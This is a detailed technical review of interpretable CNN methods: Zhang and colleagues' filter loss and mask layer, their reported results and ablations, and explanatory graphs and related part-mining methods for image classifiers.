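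The journal paper gives the gradient of the filter loss with opposite signs in its main text and its appendix. The correct sign follows from differentiating the loss. If $Z_T$ stays constant, the derivative of $p(x\mid T)$ with respect to $x_{ij}$ is $t_{ij}\,p(x\mid T)$. The derivative of $\log p(x\mid T)$ contributes an extra 1 inside the bracket, and the derivative of $\log p(x)$ cancels it after summing over the templates. This leaves

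$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} = -\sum_T \frac{p(T)\,t_{ij}\,e^{s(x,T)}}{Z_T}\Big\{s(x,T) - \log\big[Z_T\,p(x)\big]\Big\}$$

The minus sign in the appendix is correct. The expression in braces is the logarithm of $p(x\mid T)/p(x)$, which is positive when the map is more probable under the template than on average. At the peak, $t_{ij}$ is positive, so the derivative is negative, and a training step that lowers the loss raises the activation there. Far from the peak, $t_{ij}$ is negative, and the same step lowers the activation. The sign in the main text would reverse both effects.

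Zhang and colleagues keep only the term for $\hat T$ to save computation. They argue that after the early stages of training, $e^{s(x,\hat T)}$ is much larger than $e^{s(x,T)}$ for any other template. On a 14 × 14 map, a lone activation would have to reach about 450 for $e^{s(x,\hat T)}$ to be ten times as large as $e^{s(x,T)}$ for a distant template. In the journal paper, they add that the prior probability of the target location also becomes much larger than the others. The published settings fix all the priors at the same value, so this can't happen.

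They also estimate $Z_T$ from a subset of maps and replace the exponential in $p(x)$ with its average over maps. If both use the same $N$ maps, $p(x)$ becomes $1/N$ for every map, and the expression in braces compares the map's score with those of the filter's other maps. This can reverse the effect on a mixed map. In the 3 × 3 example, the map with two peaks of 90 scores 0. If $Z_T$ comes from the ten clean maps, the expression in braces is about −2.7, compared with about +1.6 for the exact $p(x)$. With the negative value, a training step would lower the highest peak and raise the other one. The reversed effect is weak because the factor $e^{s}$ is 1 for this map and 148 for a map with one clean peak. The papers do not discuss this case, and the formulas alone do not show how often it arises in training.

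### The mask layer and the additional convolutional layer

The filter loss only puts pressure on a filter, and a trained filter may still produce a second peak. Zhang and colleagues use the mask layer to remove such peaks. It finds the highest peak $\hat\mu$, multiplies the map entry by entry by the positive template for that position, and sets negative results to zero:

$$x^{\mathrm{masked}} = \max\left(x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\, 0\right)$$

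In the cat map, the activation of 8 on the head remains the highest, its four neighbours shrink to a third of their previous value relative to it, and the activation on the leg becomes zero. On a 14 × 14 map, at most 25 units remain nonzero.

A network can have the mask without the filter loss. The mask also works during testing, when no label is available, so it always uses a positive template, even for an image from another category. If a cat filter responds to a dog, the mask still passes on the strongest part of that response.

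Changing a masked-out activation does not affect the network's prediction, so the classification loss sends no gradient to it. In a network with the mask alone, nothing acts directly on the second peak, which can persist without reaching the later layers. The filter loss applies to the map before masking, so it can reduce that peak.

Masking a map does not move its highest peak, because the template is largest there. The mask therefore cannot directly change the location instability of its own layer, but it can change that of the layer above, which computes its maps from the masked ones.

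This depends on centring the mask on the highest peak, as the papers describe. The PyTorch code published by ada-shen (2020) centres it by default on the average position of the activations, weighted by strength and rounded to the nearest unit. For the invented cat map, that is row 3 and column 3, between the head and the leg, where the activation is 0. A mask of the published width centred there would remove both peaks and keep only two weak activations beside the head. The mask's maximum value is also 1 in this code, whereas in the published formula it is $\tau$, which is 1/392 for a 14 × 14 map. Results from this code may therefore differ from those in the papers.

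Zhang and colleagues apply the loss and the mask to every filter in two layers, the network's original top convolutional layer and a new convolutional layer inserted above it. The new layer has 512 filters in the VGG networks and 256 in AlexNet, an older and smaller design. Each of its filters is three units wide and high, and padding keeps the maps the same size. In VGG-16, the new layer adds about 2.4 million weights and increases the nominal receptive field from 196 to 228 pixels, which is wider than the photograph.

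The new layer and the fully connected layers above it start with untrained weights. The other layers start with weights from a network trained on 1.2 million images, and then all the layers train together. An extra layer could change the features by itself, so a fair comparison needs an ordinary network with the same extra layer, which the journal paper includes.

### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that each image contains a single object. In a photograph of two cats, a perfect head detector produces two peaks, so the loss treats it like a filter that responds to both heads and legs. The mask then removes the filter's response to one of the cats. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits where the method applies.

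Even one animal has several similar parts. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape repeated in different regions is a texture, such as a colour or an edge, rather than a part. They suggest that different filters can represent the left and right eyes, whose surroundings mirror each other. That is plausible for eyes, but a horse's four legs look much more alike and are often too far apart to fit within one template. The loss would penalise a filter that reliably detects legs unless it specialised in one of them. The loss is even less suited to stripes and spots, since a good stripe detector should activate all over a zebra.

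The templates also favour compact parts. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* by Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), a later paper co-written by Quanshi Zhang, describes the filters as limited to parts in "ball-like areas". This limit follows from the template formula. On a 14 × 14 map, a straight line of seven equal activations scores 3.6 times as much as a single activation, but a line of thirteen scores the same as a single one because its ends cancel the gain. A filter that responded along the whole of a snake would therefore gain nothing over one that responded to a single point.

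The filter loss also assumes that categories do not share parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the eyes of dogs and cats look different in context. This is harder to believe of the legs of cows and horses, where one detector could largely serve for both. The negative template pushes such a detector to stay inactive for all but one animal, so the network needs separate leg filters for each species, from a limited supply. A layer of 512 filters has about 17 for each of thirty categories, but only about one for every two categories if there are a thousand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal paper that accuracy may suffer when there are many categories unless the layer has a very large number of filters. In the online version of the conference paper, they left filters for shared parts and for textures to future work.

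The loss also treats every filter separately, although Shen and colleagues note that CNNs usually represent one part with a set of filters. It doesn't prevent a hundred filters from all representing the head, or ensure that any filter represents the tail.

The filter loss is applied only to upper layers because of its assumption about repeated shapes. An edge detector in an early layer should respond wherever the image has an edge of the right kind. The filter loss would push it to respond to only one such edge, so later layers would lose information they use to detect parts.

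Residual networks pose a different difficulty because their skip connections can combine patterns from several filters in a single feature map. A penalty on that map then doesn't act on one filter alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the loss on these networks because they wanted to keep the evaluation simple. ada-shen's code supports ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but its documentation reports no results for them. Shen and colleagues did train residual networks to have clearer filters, but they used a different loss, which groups similar filters and doesn't use templates.

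## What training with the filter loss changes

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter loss on AlexNet, VGG-16, and the shallower VGG-M and VGG-S. In the single-category tests, a network learned to tell images of one kind of animal from all other images. These 37 tasks covered 30 animals from ILSVRC, six from Pascal VOC Part, and the birds of CUB200-2011. In the multi-category tests, which left out AlexNet, one network had to distinguish all six Pascal animals or all 30 ILSVRC animals. Some of these networks used a softmax loss, which treats the categories as mutually exclusive, and others used a logistic loss, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision.

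An interpretable CNN is a network with the additional convolutional layer, the mask layer and the filter loss. The ordinary networks used for comparison were trained on the same images and also started from pre-trained convolutional layers.

The conference paper by Zhang and colleagues and their later journal paper give the same main results to the third decimal place, so these results count as one measurement. The journal paper also reports results for two intermediate networks, one with only the extra layer and one with the mask but no filter loss. These networks matter most for judging what the filter loss does.

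### Overlap with parts and steadiness of the peak

Training with the filter loss raised part interpretability, which measures how often a filter overlaps its best-matching part, in every network. In the single-category tests on VOC Part, it rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16, from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet, from 0.357 to 0.708 for VGG-M and from 0.257 to 0.390 for VGG-S. Of the 24 combinations of network and animal, only VGG-S on sheep got worse.

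The score also rose in the multi-category tests, from 0.723 to 0.897 for VGG-16 with softmax. The ordinary network's 0.723 is surprisingly high, since an ordinary VGG-16 trained on one animal at a time scored only 0.495. Changing the task made nearly as much difference as making the network interpretable. The scoring may be part of the reason, because the multi-category test counts each filter only on the animal that activates it most.

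Location instability measures how much a filter's peak moves relative to landmarks. For VGG-16, it fell from 0.139 to 0.096 on VOC Part, from 0.144 to 0.085 on ILSVRC, and from 0.137 to 0.076 on CUB200-2011. The other designs improved by similar or larger amounts. VGG-M had the largest drop, from 0.148 to 0.065 on CUB200-2011.

Zhang and colleagues labelled filters by hand with part names, and these labels do not quite fit their statement that interpretable CNNs usually encode heads. "Torso" is the most common label for birds, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. Even if eyes, ears, noses and faces all count as heads, head filters are a majority only for cats (90%) and cows (56%). The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/52, apart from one rounding slip, which suggests that they labelled 52 filters per network.

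### The extra layer, the mask and the loss

An interpretable CNN differs from an ordinary one in three ways, and any of them could steady the peaks. For the single-category tests on VOC Part, Zhang and colleagues report the location instability of the top convolutional layer at each stage:

| Network | Ordinary | Extra layer | Extra layer and mask | Extra layer, mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
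| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The extra layer alone accounts for about a third of the improvement in VGG-16. On CUB200-2011 it accounts for about two thirds, lowering the figure from 0.137 to 0.097. The mask and the loss together then lower it to 0.076. Zhang and colleagues' method still beats an ordinary network with the extra layer in every test where they report both.

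Nearly all the remaining improvement on VOC Part comes from the mask. It lowers the instability by 0.031 in VGG-16 and by 0.037 to 0.047 in the other networks. Adding the filter loss then changes the average instability by at most 0.002, and in VGG-16 the change is an increase. Among the 24 combinations of network and animal, the loss lowers the instability in 15, raises it in eight and leaves one unchanged. The largest difference is for VGG-16 on cats, where the loss raises the instability from 0.087 to 0.098. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between training runs, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may be due to chance.

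The mask can have this effect because the top layer computes its maps from the masked maps of the interpretable layer below. Once the mask has removed a second patch, a filter in the top layer can no longer respond to it.

In the first interpretable layer, which receives unmasked input, the filter loss does make a difference. Zhang and colleagues measured this only for VGG-16, against the corresponding layer of an ordinary network with an extra layer on top:

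| Dataset | Ordinary | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| ILSVRC | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

The loss lowers the instability for all thirty ILSVRC animals and for five of the six in VOC Part. Adding the loss to the mask reduces it from 0.142 to 0.095 for zebras, but only from 0.162 to 0.157 for lizards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss forces each filter to focus on a specific part. But in the top layer of VGG-16, the filters are about equally stable on VOC Part with and without the loss.

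This weakens the claim that the filter loss produces more meaningful features, at least if "meaningful" means having a steady peak. The interpretable CNN has steadier peaks than an ordinary network, but in the top layer this is mostly because of the mask. The loss could still be useful without the mask if the two have much the same effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a network with the loss alone, so their results can't show whether it is.

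They also do not report part interpretability for the network with only the mask or the one with only the extra layer, so we cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 comes from the filter loss. The mask could account for much of it, since they compute the overlap after masking.

### How much activation lies near the peak

The clearest effect of the loss is on the shape of the feature maps before masking. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues introduced activation purity, which they call "semantic purity". This is the share of all activation that falls where the mask is positive:

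$$\mathrm{purity} = \frac{\sum_f \sum_{i,j} \max(0, x_{ij})\, \mathbf{1}\left(T_{\hat\mu,ij} > 0\right)}{\sum_f \sum_{i,j} \max(0, x_{ij})}$$

Here $x$ is the map of filter $f$ before masking, and $T_{\hat\mu}$ is the template centred on the map's highest peak. In the invented cat map, the template is positive on the head's peak and its four neighbours. These five units contribute 12 of the map's total activation of 22, so the map's purity is about 0.55. A map with the same activation everywhere would have a purity of about 0.13 on a 14 × 14 grid, because an interior template is positive on 25 of the 196 units.

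| Network | VOC Part, mask only | VOC Part, with filter loss | ILSVRC, mask only | ILSVRC, with filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.459 |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 | 0.226 | 0.420 |

Purity is higher with the filter loss for every animal in every network, 108 comparisons in all. This result is too consistent to be due to chance, unlike the small differences in location instability.

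Purity is weaker evidence about meaning, however. It uses the same templates that the loss trains the filters to match, so a higher purity mainly confirms that training worked as designed. Like the loss, purity does not depend on what the image shows at the peak, so even a filter that fired at random places could reach a purity of 1. In the journal paper, the width of the templates can also change during training, and a wider template would raise the purity even if the maps stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues do not give the final widths.

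The absolute purity values are modest too. On average, 43% of the activation in VGG-16 still lies outside the mask on VOC Part, as does 59% in VGG-S. The VGG-16 average is about the same as the score of the invented cat map, which has one peak on the head and another on the leg. The average filter doesn't necessarily respond to two parts, since weak activation scattered across the map lowers the purity as much as a second peak does. But the loss alone doesn't reduce the maps to a single peak, and the network still relies on the mask for that.

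### Responses to the target animal and to others

The loss is also supposed to tie each filter to one category. Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks trained on the six VOC Part animals. They assigned each filter a target category and recorded the highest activation in each of its maps, then averaged these values separately for images of the target and of other animals:

| Network | Classification loss | Mask only: target | Mask only: others | With filter loss: target | With filter loss: others |
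|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | logistic | 40.5 | 12.9 | 948.9 | 81.5 |
| VGG-16 | softmax | 67.0 | 6.0 | 106.7 | 5.1 |
| VGG-M | logistic | 18.6 | 6.3 | 107.9 | 7.5 |
| VGG-M | softmax | 4.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| VGG-S | logistic | 18.9 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 10.5 |
| VGG-S | softmax | 11.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 3.1 |

The ratio between the two responses increases in all six cases. In VGG-16 with a logistic loss, a filter responds 3.1 times as strongly to its target with the mask alone, and 11.6 times as strongly with the filter loss. The smallest gain with a logistic loss is in VGG-S, from 2.3 to 3.1 times.

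With the filter loss, the filters' responses to other animals do not generally weaken, although the negative template should weaken them. The average response rises in four cases, stays the same in one and falls in one. The filters become more selective mainly because they respond more strongly to their target. Later layers can rescale the activations, so the ratio between the responses to the target and to other animals matters more for classification than their absolute values. But a person looking at the feature maps would still see a cat filter respond to a photograph of a dog.

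The jump from 40.5 to 948.9 in VGG-16 may come from the weight of the loss. This weight grows with the filter's average peak, so the stronger a filter's peaks are, the more the loss pushes them up. Dividing by the epoch number counteracts this only gradually.

Individual filters also become better at recognising an animal. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CUB200-2011 by using a single filter's highest activation to separate birds from random images, with the threshold that gave the best accuracy. Averaged over all filters, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 82.4% in VGG-16, from 69.9% to 80.2% in VGG-M and from 68.7% to 75.1% in AlexNet. The test does not depend on templates or part annotations, but a filter could do well by detecting feathers anywhere on the bird. There are also no figures for the mask alone.

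### Accuracy and robustness

Interpretable CNNs were less accurate than ordinary ones in all twelve single-category comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report. The drop ranged from 0.24 percentage points for AlexNet on CUB200-2011 to 3.27 for VGG-16 on VOC Part. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, which means its share of wrong answers more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

The filter loss is not always responsible. The journal paper gives one accuracy figure per network for the mask alone, apparently for VOC Part:

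| Network | Ordinary | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40% | 93.98% | 93.93% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 97.02% | 95.39% |
| VGG-M | 96.82% | 93.13% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 97.74% | 93.83% | 95.47% |

If these figures refer to VOC Part, the mask and the loss each lower VGG-16's accuracy by about 1.6 points. In VGG-M and VGG-S, the mask alone lowers accuracy more than the mask and filter loss together, so adding the loss recovers part of the accuracy. The loss may help by concentrating activation near the peak, since the mask discards everything far from it.

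In the multi-category tests, interpretable CNNs were more accurate than ordinary ones. With softmax on VOC Part, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16, from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning in early epochs make the rest of the training easier. The interpretable networks' extra layer could also explain the gain, and they don't report the accuracy of an ordinary network with an extra layer. The gain was largest where the ordinary network was least accurate, so the less accurate ordinary networks may have been poorly trained.

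The accuracies with a logistic loss look better than they are because Zhang and colleagues average over separate yes-or-no decisions, most of which should be "no". With thirty animals and one animal per image, a network that always answered "no" would be right 29 times out of 30, or 96.67% of the time. The ordinary VGG-M reached 96.73% on ILSVRC, hardly better, and the interpretable version reached 97.99%. That is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about whether the filter loss would help a network that already worked well.

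The interpretable CNNs were also slightly easier to fool. An adversarial attack changes an image by a small amount, chosen to make the network misclassify it. In tests on birds, Zhang and colleagues measured the average size of the change as the root mean square over the image:

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.00302 ± 0.00123 | 0.00243 ± 0.00120 |
| VGG-S | 0.00305 ± 0.00120 | 0.00266 ± 0.00133 |
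| VGG-16 | 0.00293 ± 0.00128 | 0.00280 ± 0.00152 |

The necessary change was 20% smaller for VGG-M but only 4% smaller for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to interpretable CNNs ignoring textures and relying only on parts. This is plausible, since a network that uses fewer cues has fewer left when one fails. But the ranges overlap heavily, and without the number of images it is hard to tell whether the difference for VGG-16 is more than chance.

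### Replications and residual networks

All these results come from the group that developed the method. A brief search of papers and public code up to October 2026 found no independent replication. The decision-tree paper uses the filter loss, but it shares two authors with the original work and does not measure the filters again.

The most complete public PyTorch version is ada-shen's code, which also supports DenseNet-121, another network that passes the outputs of earlier layers directly to later ones. It includes scripts for measuring how steady the peaks are and can load two datasets of human faces, so it would allow tests well beyond the original animals. It comes without results, and it is probably not independent, because ada-shen also hosts the code for *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, which Quanshi Zhang co-wrote. A smaller project, hnaik's *iconn*,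 has an "interpretable" architecture with several kinds of template and a program for simple two-dimensional shapes, but its documentation includes no results.

Later research on residual networks has tested other methods. *PICNN* (2023) introduces a loss that ties filters to categories and compares it on ResNet-18 with an ordinary network, Shen and colleagues' compositional network and a method called class-specific gates. The filter loss is not named in that comparison, so its effect on a residual network remains unknown, although the public code would make the experiment fairly easy to run.

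## Mining part patterns: explanatory graphs and activation constellations

Zhang and colleagues compared the filter loss with two mining methods, the explanatory graph and activation constellations. Both look for responses that keep a regular arrangement across photographs, because the parts of an animal tend to do so and background clutter does not.

### A feature map as a mixture of parts

Zhang and colleagues start from a filter whose feature map has several peaks. Some peaks mark parts of an animal, and others come from the background or from texture. The height of a peak doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so the researchers look at how other filters respond around it. If a peak marks a real part, such as a horse's ear, they expect other filters to respond to neighbouring parts at nearly constant displacements across images. A peak caused by a leaf in the background lacks this consistent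 pattern around it.

To turn this into a model, they treat the feature map as a scatter of points. A unit $x$ with normalised activation $f_x$ counts as

$$F(x) = \beta \cdot \max(f_x, 0)$$

points at its position. With their setting of $\beta = 1$, an activation of 8 stands for eight points in the same place. Each filter has a set of $N$ nodes, one for each part pattern it might contain, and these nodes together must explain where the points lie:

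$$P(\mathbf{X}\mid \mathbf{R},\theta)=\prod_{x}\Big\{\sum_{V\in\Omega_d\cup\{V_{\text{none}}\}}P(V)\,P(\mathbf{p}_x\mid V,\mathbf{R},\theta)\Big\}^{F(x)}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the output of the layer, $\Omega_d$ is the set of nodes for unit $x$'s filter, and $\mathbf{p}_x$ is the unit's position projected onto the photograph. $\mathbf{R}$ holds the positions already found for the nodes of the layer above, and $\theta$ holds the parameters to be learned. All components have the same prior probability, $P(V) = 1/(N+1)$. The extra component $V_{\text{none}}$ has the same density everywhere and accounts for activations that don't fit any part.

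### Where a node expects its part

Edges connect each node $V$ to $M = 15$ related nodes in the layer above. Every related node $V'$ predicts where $V$ should be, and the model combines the predictions:

$$P(\mathbf{p}_x\mid V,\mathbf{R},\theta)=\gamma\prod_{V'\in E_V}\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{p}_x\mid \mu_V-\mu_{V'}+\mathbf{p}_{V'},\;\sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/M}$$

Here $E_V$ is the set of related nodes, $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the usual positions of the two nodes, $\mathbf{p}_{V'}$ is the position of $V'$ in this image, and $\gamma$ is a normalising constant. The Gaussian $\mathcal{N}$ is highest where the displacement between the two nodes equals its usual value, $\mu_V-\mu_{V'}$.

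The product simplifies. The exponents of the Gaussians are averaged, which gives another Gaussian with its centre at $\mu_V + \Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{V'} (\mathbf{p}_{V'}-\mu_{V'})/\sigma_{V'}^2}{\sum_{V'} 1/\sigma_{V'}^2}$$

This is a weighted average of how far the related nodes have moved from their usual positions. If a horse stands 30 pixels further to the right than usual, the related nodes have all moved by about 30 pixels, and the model predicts that the part represented by $V$ has too. The exponent $1/M$ keeps the variance from becoming too small. Without it, fifteen related nodes with equal variances would shrink the variance to a fifteenth, as if they were independent measurements.

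The top layer has no layer above it, so its nodes have a fixed expected position in the image, with $P(\mathbf{p}_x\mid V,\mathbf{R},\theta)=\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{p}_x\mid\mu_V,\sigma_V^2)$. This is reasonable only because Zhang and colleagues crop every photograph to the animal, so heads and legs tend to appear in similar places.

### Splitting a head from a neck

An invented example shows how the model separates the two meanings of a filter that responds to a horse's head and neck. It uses only horizontal positions in an image 224 pixels wide. In the layer above, a muzzle node usually lies at position 40. The filter has a head node that usually lies at 60 and a neck node that usually lies at 100, both with a standard deviation of 15 pixels. The noise component has a density of 1/224 at every position.

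In a new photograph, the muzzle node lies at 70, which is 30 pixels to the right of its usual position. The head node's expected position moves to 90 and the neck node's to 130. The filter's map has an activation of 8 at position 92, 6 at position 133 and 3 at position 200. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each component produced each peak:

| Position | Activation | Head node | Neck node | Noise |
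|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 8 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 133 | 6 | 1% | 84% | 14% |
| 200 | 3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The two meanings of the filter now belong to separate nodes, and the model treats the third peak as noise. This result depends on the 30-pixel shift from the muzzle. Without it, the neck node's expected position would still be 100, and the node would receive 76% of the peak on the head. Nodes in the top layer are always at risk of this error, because there is no higher node from which the model can infer the animal's position.

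### Learning from the top layer down

For each layer, learning looks for the usual positions and edges that make the feature maps of all training images as probable as possible:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{\theta}\prod_{I}P(\mathbf{X}^I\mid\mathbf{R}^I,\theta)$$

It begins with random positions $\mu_V$ and then repeats three steps 20 times:

1. Compute every node's share of every activation, as in the table for the horse.
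2. Move each node's usual position towards the activations it explains.
3. Choose for each node the 15 nodes in the layer above that make the feature maps most probable.

The second step follows the gradient of the log-probability. Inserting the combined Gaussian, with variance $\tilde\sigma_V^2$, turns the published update into

$$\mu_V \leftarrow \mu_V + \eta\sum_{I}\sum_{x} F(x)\,P(V\mid \mathbf{p}_x,\mathbf{R},\theta)\,\frac{\mathbf{p}_x-\mu_V-\Delta_{I,V}}{\tilde\sigma_V^2}$$

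where $\eta$ is the step size. Each activation pulls the node in proportion to its strength, its distance from the expected position and the node's share of it. In the horse example, both nodes move slightly to the right, because both peaks lie 2 or 3 pixels to the right of where the model expected them. The third step is greedy, meaning that it does not try every possible set of 15. It favours upper nodes whose displacement from $V$ changes little between images.

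When a layer is finished, the method locates its nodes in every training image. These positions become $\mathbf{R}$ for the next layer down, so a mistake in the top layer can shift the expected positions in all the layers below.

The same rule locates nodes in a new image. Each node goes to the unit of its filter with the highest product of activation and spatial fit:

$$\hat{x}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x}\;F(x)\,P(\mathbf{p}_x\mid V,\mathbf{R},\theta)$$

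For the neck node, this product is 0.156 at position 133 and 0.009 at position 92, although the activation at 92 is stronger. The graph can therefore find a part at a filter's second-highest peak, which a method that uses only the maximum would miss.

The formula always returns a position, even when the part is missing from the photograph, so only a low score shows that the part was not detected. For their visualisations, Zhang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 10% or 50% of the nodes in an image.

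### Limits of separation by position

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out how many patterns activate each filter, but their method doesn't show this because they set the number of nodes in advance. For VGG-16, they used the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers, with 40 nodes per filter in the lower two and 20 in the upper two. Each of these layers has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. A filter that responds only to heads receives as many nodes as one in the same layer that responds to heads, legs and tails. Several nodes may therefore represent the same part, so splitting a filter into 20 nodes is not evidence that 20 patterns activate it.

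The model also distinguishes patterns only by their position relative to other patterns, not by what the image shows at a peak. If a filter responds to two different shapes that appear in the same place, such as an open eye in some photographs and a closed one in others, the model assigns both to the same node.

Another problem is that objects can face different directions. A horse's neck lies to the right of its head when the horse faces left, and to the left when it faces right, so a single Gaussian displacement cannot describe both. The graph has enough nodes to use one for each direction, but it still assigns a position to the left-facing node when a horse faces right. The node therefore has a clear meaning only on images where its score is high. Parts that move freely, such as tails, also vary in displacement, which makes them harder for the graph to follow than a muzzle or an ear.

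*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* also acknowledges that the graph only roughly represents what the network has learned, and that textures are still difficult to separate from a filter. The noise component discards textures along with background activations. If the network recognises a zebra mainly by its stripes, the graph may therefore leave out the main reason for the classification.

Because the method only reads activations, it works on networks that the filter loss has not been tested on. Zhang and colleagues built graphs for residual networks with 50 and 152 layers, using three layers of each. The maps in these layers were 28, 14 and 7 units wide, and they gave the filters 40, 20 and 10 nodes respectively. They also built graphs for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images. This encoder doesn't classify images, whereas training with the filter loss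 needs category labels.

### Whether a node keeps to one part

To test the nodes, Zhang and colleagues trained all four networks on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011. For each node, they ranked the images by the node's score and took the top ones until these made up 30% of its total score. Human raters then counted how many of the marked regions showed the same part, and the share that did is the node's purity. For comparison, the raters also judged whole feature maps of ordinary filters and the highest peaks of those maps.

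Zhang and colleagues report that the nodes represented explicit parts, while the ordinary filters mixed several. This result, based on human judgement rather than overlap with outlines, supports the idea that the graph separates meanings. Two features of the design limit its relevance to the filter loss. The purity scores come from the second layer of the graph, which in VGG-16 is the tenth convolutional layer, whereas the filter loss acts on the top of the network. The raters also saw only the images on which a node scored highest, where its meaning is most likely to be clear.

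A layer with $D$ filters has many more than $D$ nodes, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average purity of only the $D$ nodes with the highest total scores, which they describe as a fair comparison with the filters. In VGG-16, however, this compares the highest-scoring fortieth of the nodes with all the filters, so it doesn't show that a typical node is purer than a well-chosen filter.

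In all four networks, the nodes' positions also varied less relative to landmarks than the peaks of ordinary filters did. The model's design makes this likely, because it draws each node towards its expected position. In the top layer, that position is a fixed point, so a node could look steady even if its filter fired almost everywhere on the animal.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the activations that belonged to the highest-scoring 10% of nodes, set the rest to zero, and used a second network to reconstruct the photograph from what was left. The reconstructions showed the animal but not the background or fine details. This suggests that the nodes mostly lie on the animal, although it doesn't show that each node follows one part.

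### Finding heads from three examples

Zhang and colleagues also used the nodes to locate animals' heads with very few labels. They built the graph without part labels, then marked the head in three photographs of each kind of animal. Each marked head served as a template for a different appearance or pose. They connected the nodes to the templates with an And-Or graph, a hierarchy in which some levels choose one of several alternatives and others combine all their components.

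The process has four levels. In a new photograph, the method first matches each node to the best unit in its filter's map. Each template then adds up its nodes' scores and estimates the head's position from the nodes' positions, using the displacement between each node and the head in the marked example. At the top level, the method chooses the highest-scoring of the three templates.

A template retrieves the nodes that scored highest near the marked head. "Near" is a loose requirement, because the Gaussian that weights distance has a standard deviation of 30% of the image's width. Each template uses 10% of all nodes for ILSVRC and CUB200-2011 and 40% for VOC Part, or about 6,100 and 24,600 nodes with the published settings for VGG-16, although Zhang and Zhu write of retrieving "hundreds".

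They compared the method with several others that had the same three labels. The table gives the distance between the predicted and the true centre of the head, as a fraction of the diagonal of the box around the animal:

| Method | CUB200-2011 | VOC Part | ILSVRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph with And-Or graph | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| And-Or graph with patterns mined from labelled parts | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
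| Part detector discovery | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Linear classifier on features of image patches | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Fast R-CNN, trained on whole animals and then heads | 0.413 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) used a method called part detector discovery to pick one channel for each labelled part. Fast R-CNN is a standard object detector.

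Zhang and Zhu say the explanatory graph reduces the error by about a third compared with the second-best method. That fits ILSVRC, where the error is 32% lower than the linear classifier's. It is 27% lower on VOC Part, and on CUB200-2011 it is 63% lower than the error of part detector discovery. But this summary leaves out the other And-Or graph, an earlier method from the same group. Compared with that method, the explanatory graph reduces the error by 7% on ILSVRC, 6% on CUB200-2011 and 0.1% on VOC Part.

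The small differences suggest that much of the success comes from combining many patterns in an And-Or graph, whichever patterns they are. The explanatory graph still has a practical advantage, because it needs no part labels to find its nodes and can reuse them for any part. An And-Or graph built on the highest peaks of ordinary filters would have shown how much splitting those filters helps.

Some of the other methods are also weak baselines. Two points placed at random in a square image lie 0.37 diagonals apart on average. Three of the nine baselines on CUB200-2011 had larger errors than that, including both versions of Fast R-CNN, a detector that needs more than three examples to train.

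The explanatory graph did poorly in some categories, which the averages don't show. On cows in VOC Part, it had an error of 0.258, and five of the nine baselines did better. It was the most accurate method for 24 of the 30 ILSVRC animals, but not for turtles, dogs, zebras, swine, hippos or elephants. Its predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 39.1% of cases on ILSVRC and 20.3% on VOC Part, compared with 31.9% and 15.5% for the better version of Fast R-CNN. The graph's rates are low partly because it estimates only the centre of a part, not its size.

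The test gives indirect evidence about what each node represents. A node on a horse's neck can help locate the head if the distance between them is steady, and thousands of imprecise nodes can give a precise average. The results show that the graph as a whole contains reliable information about where parts are, but not that any single node is a clean head detector.

### Choosing one channel for each labelled part

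Simon and Rodner's constellation model developed from part detector discovery, in which Simon and colleagues investigated whether a network trained on general photographs already contains detectors for the parts of a bird. They used the 256 channels of the last pooling layer in a network like AlexNet. Each channel is the output of one filter, reduced by pooling to a 6 × 6 grid of numbers that is too coarse to locate a beak.

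They therefore worked out which pixels influence the channel most. They added up the channel's output and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel:

$$m_{x,y}^{(p)}(I)=\frac{\partial}{\partial I_{x,y}}\sum_{j,j'}f_{j,j'}^{(p)}(I)$$

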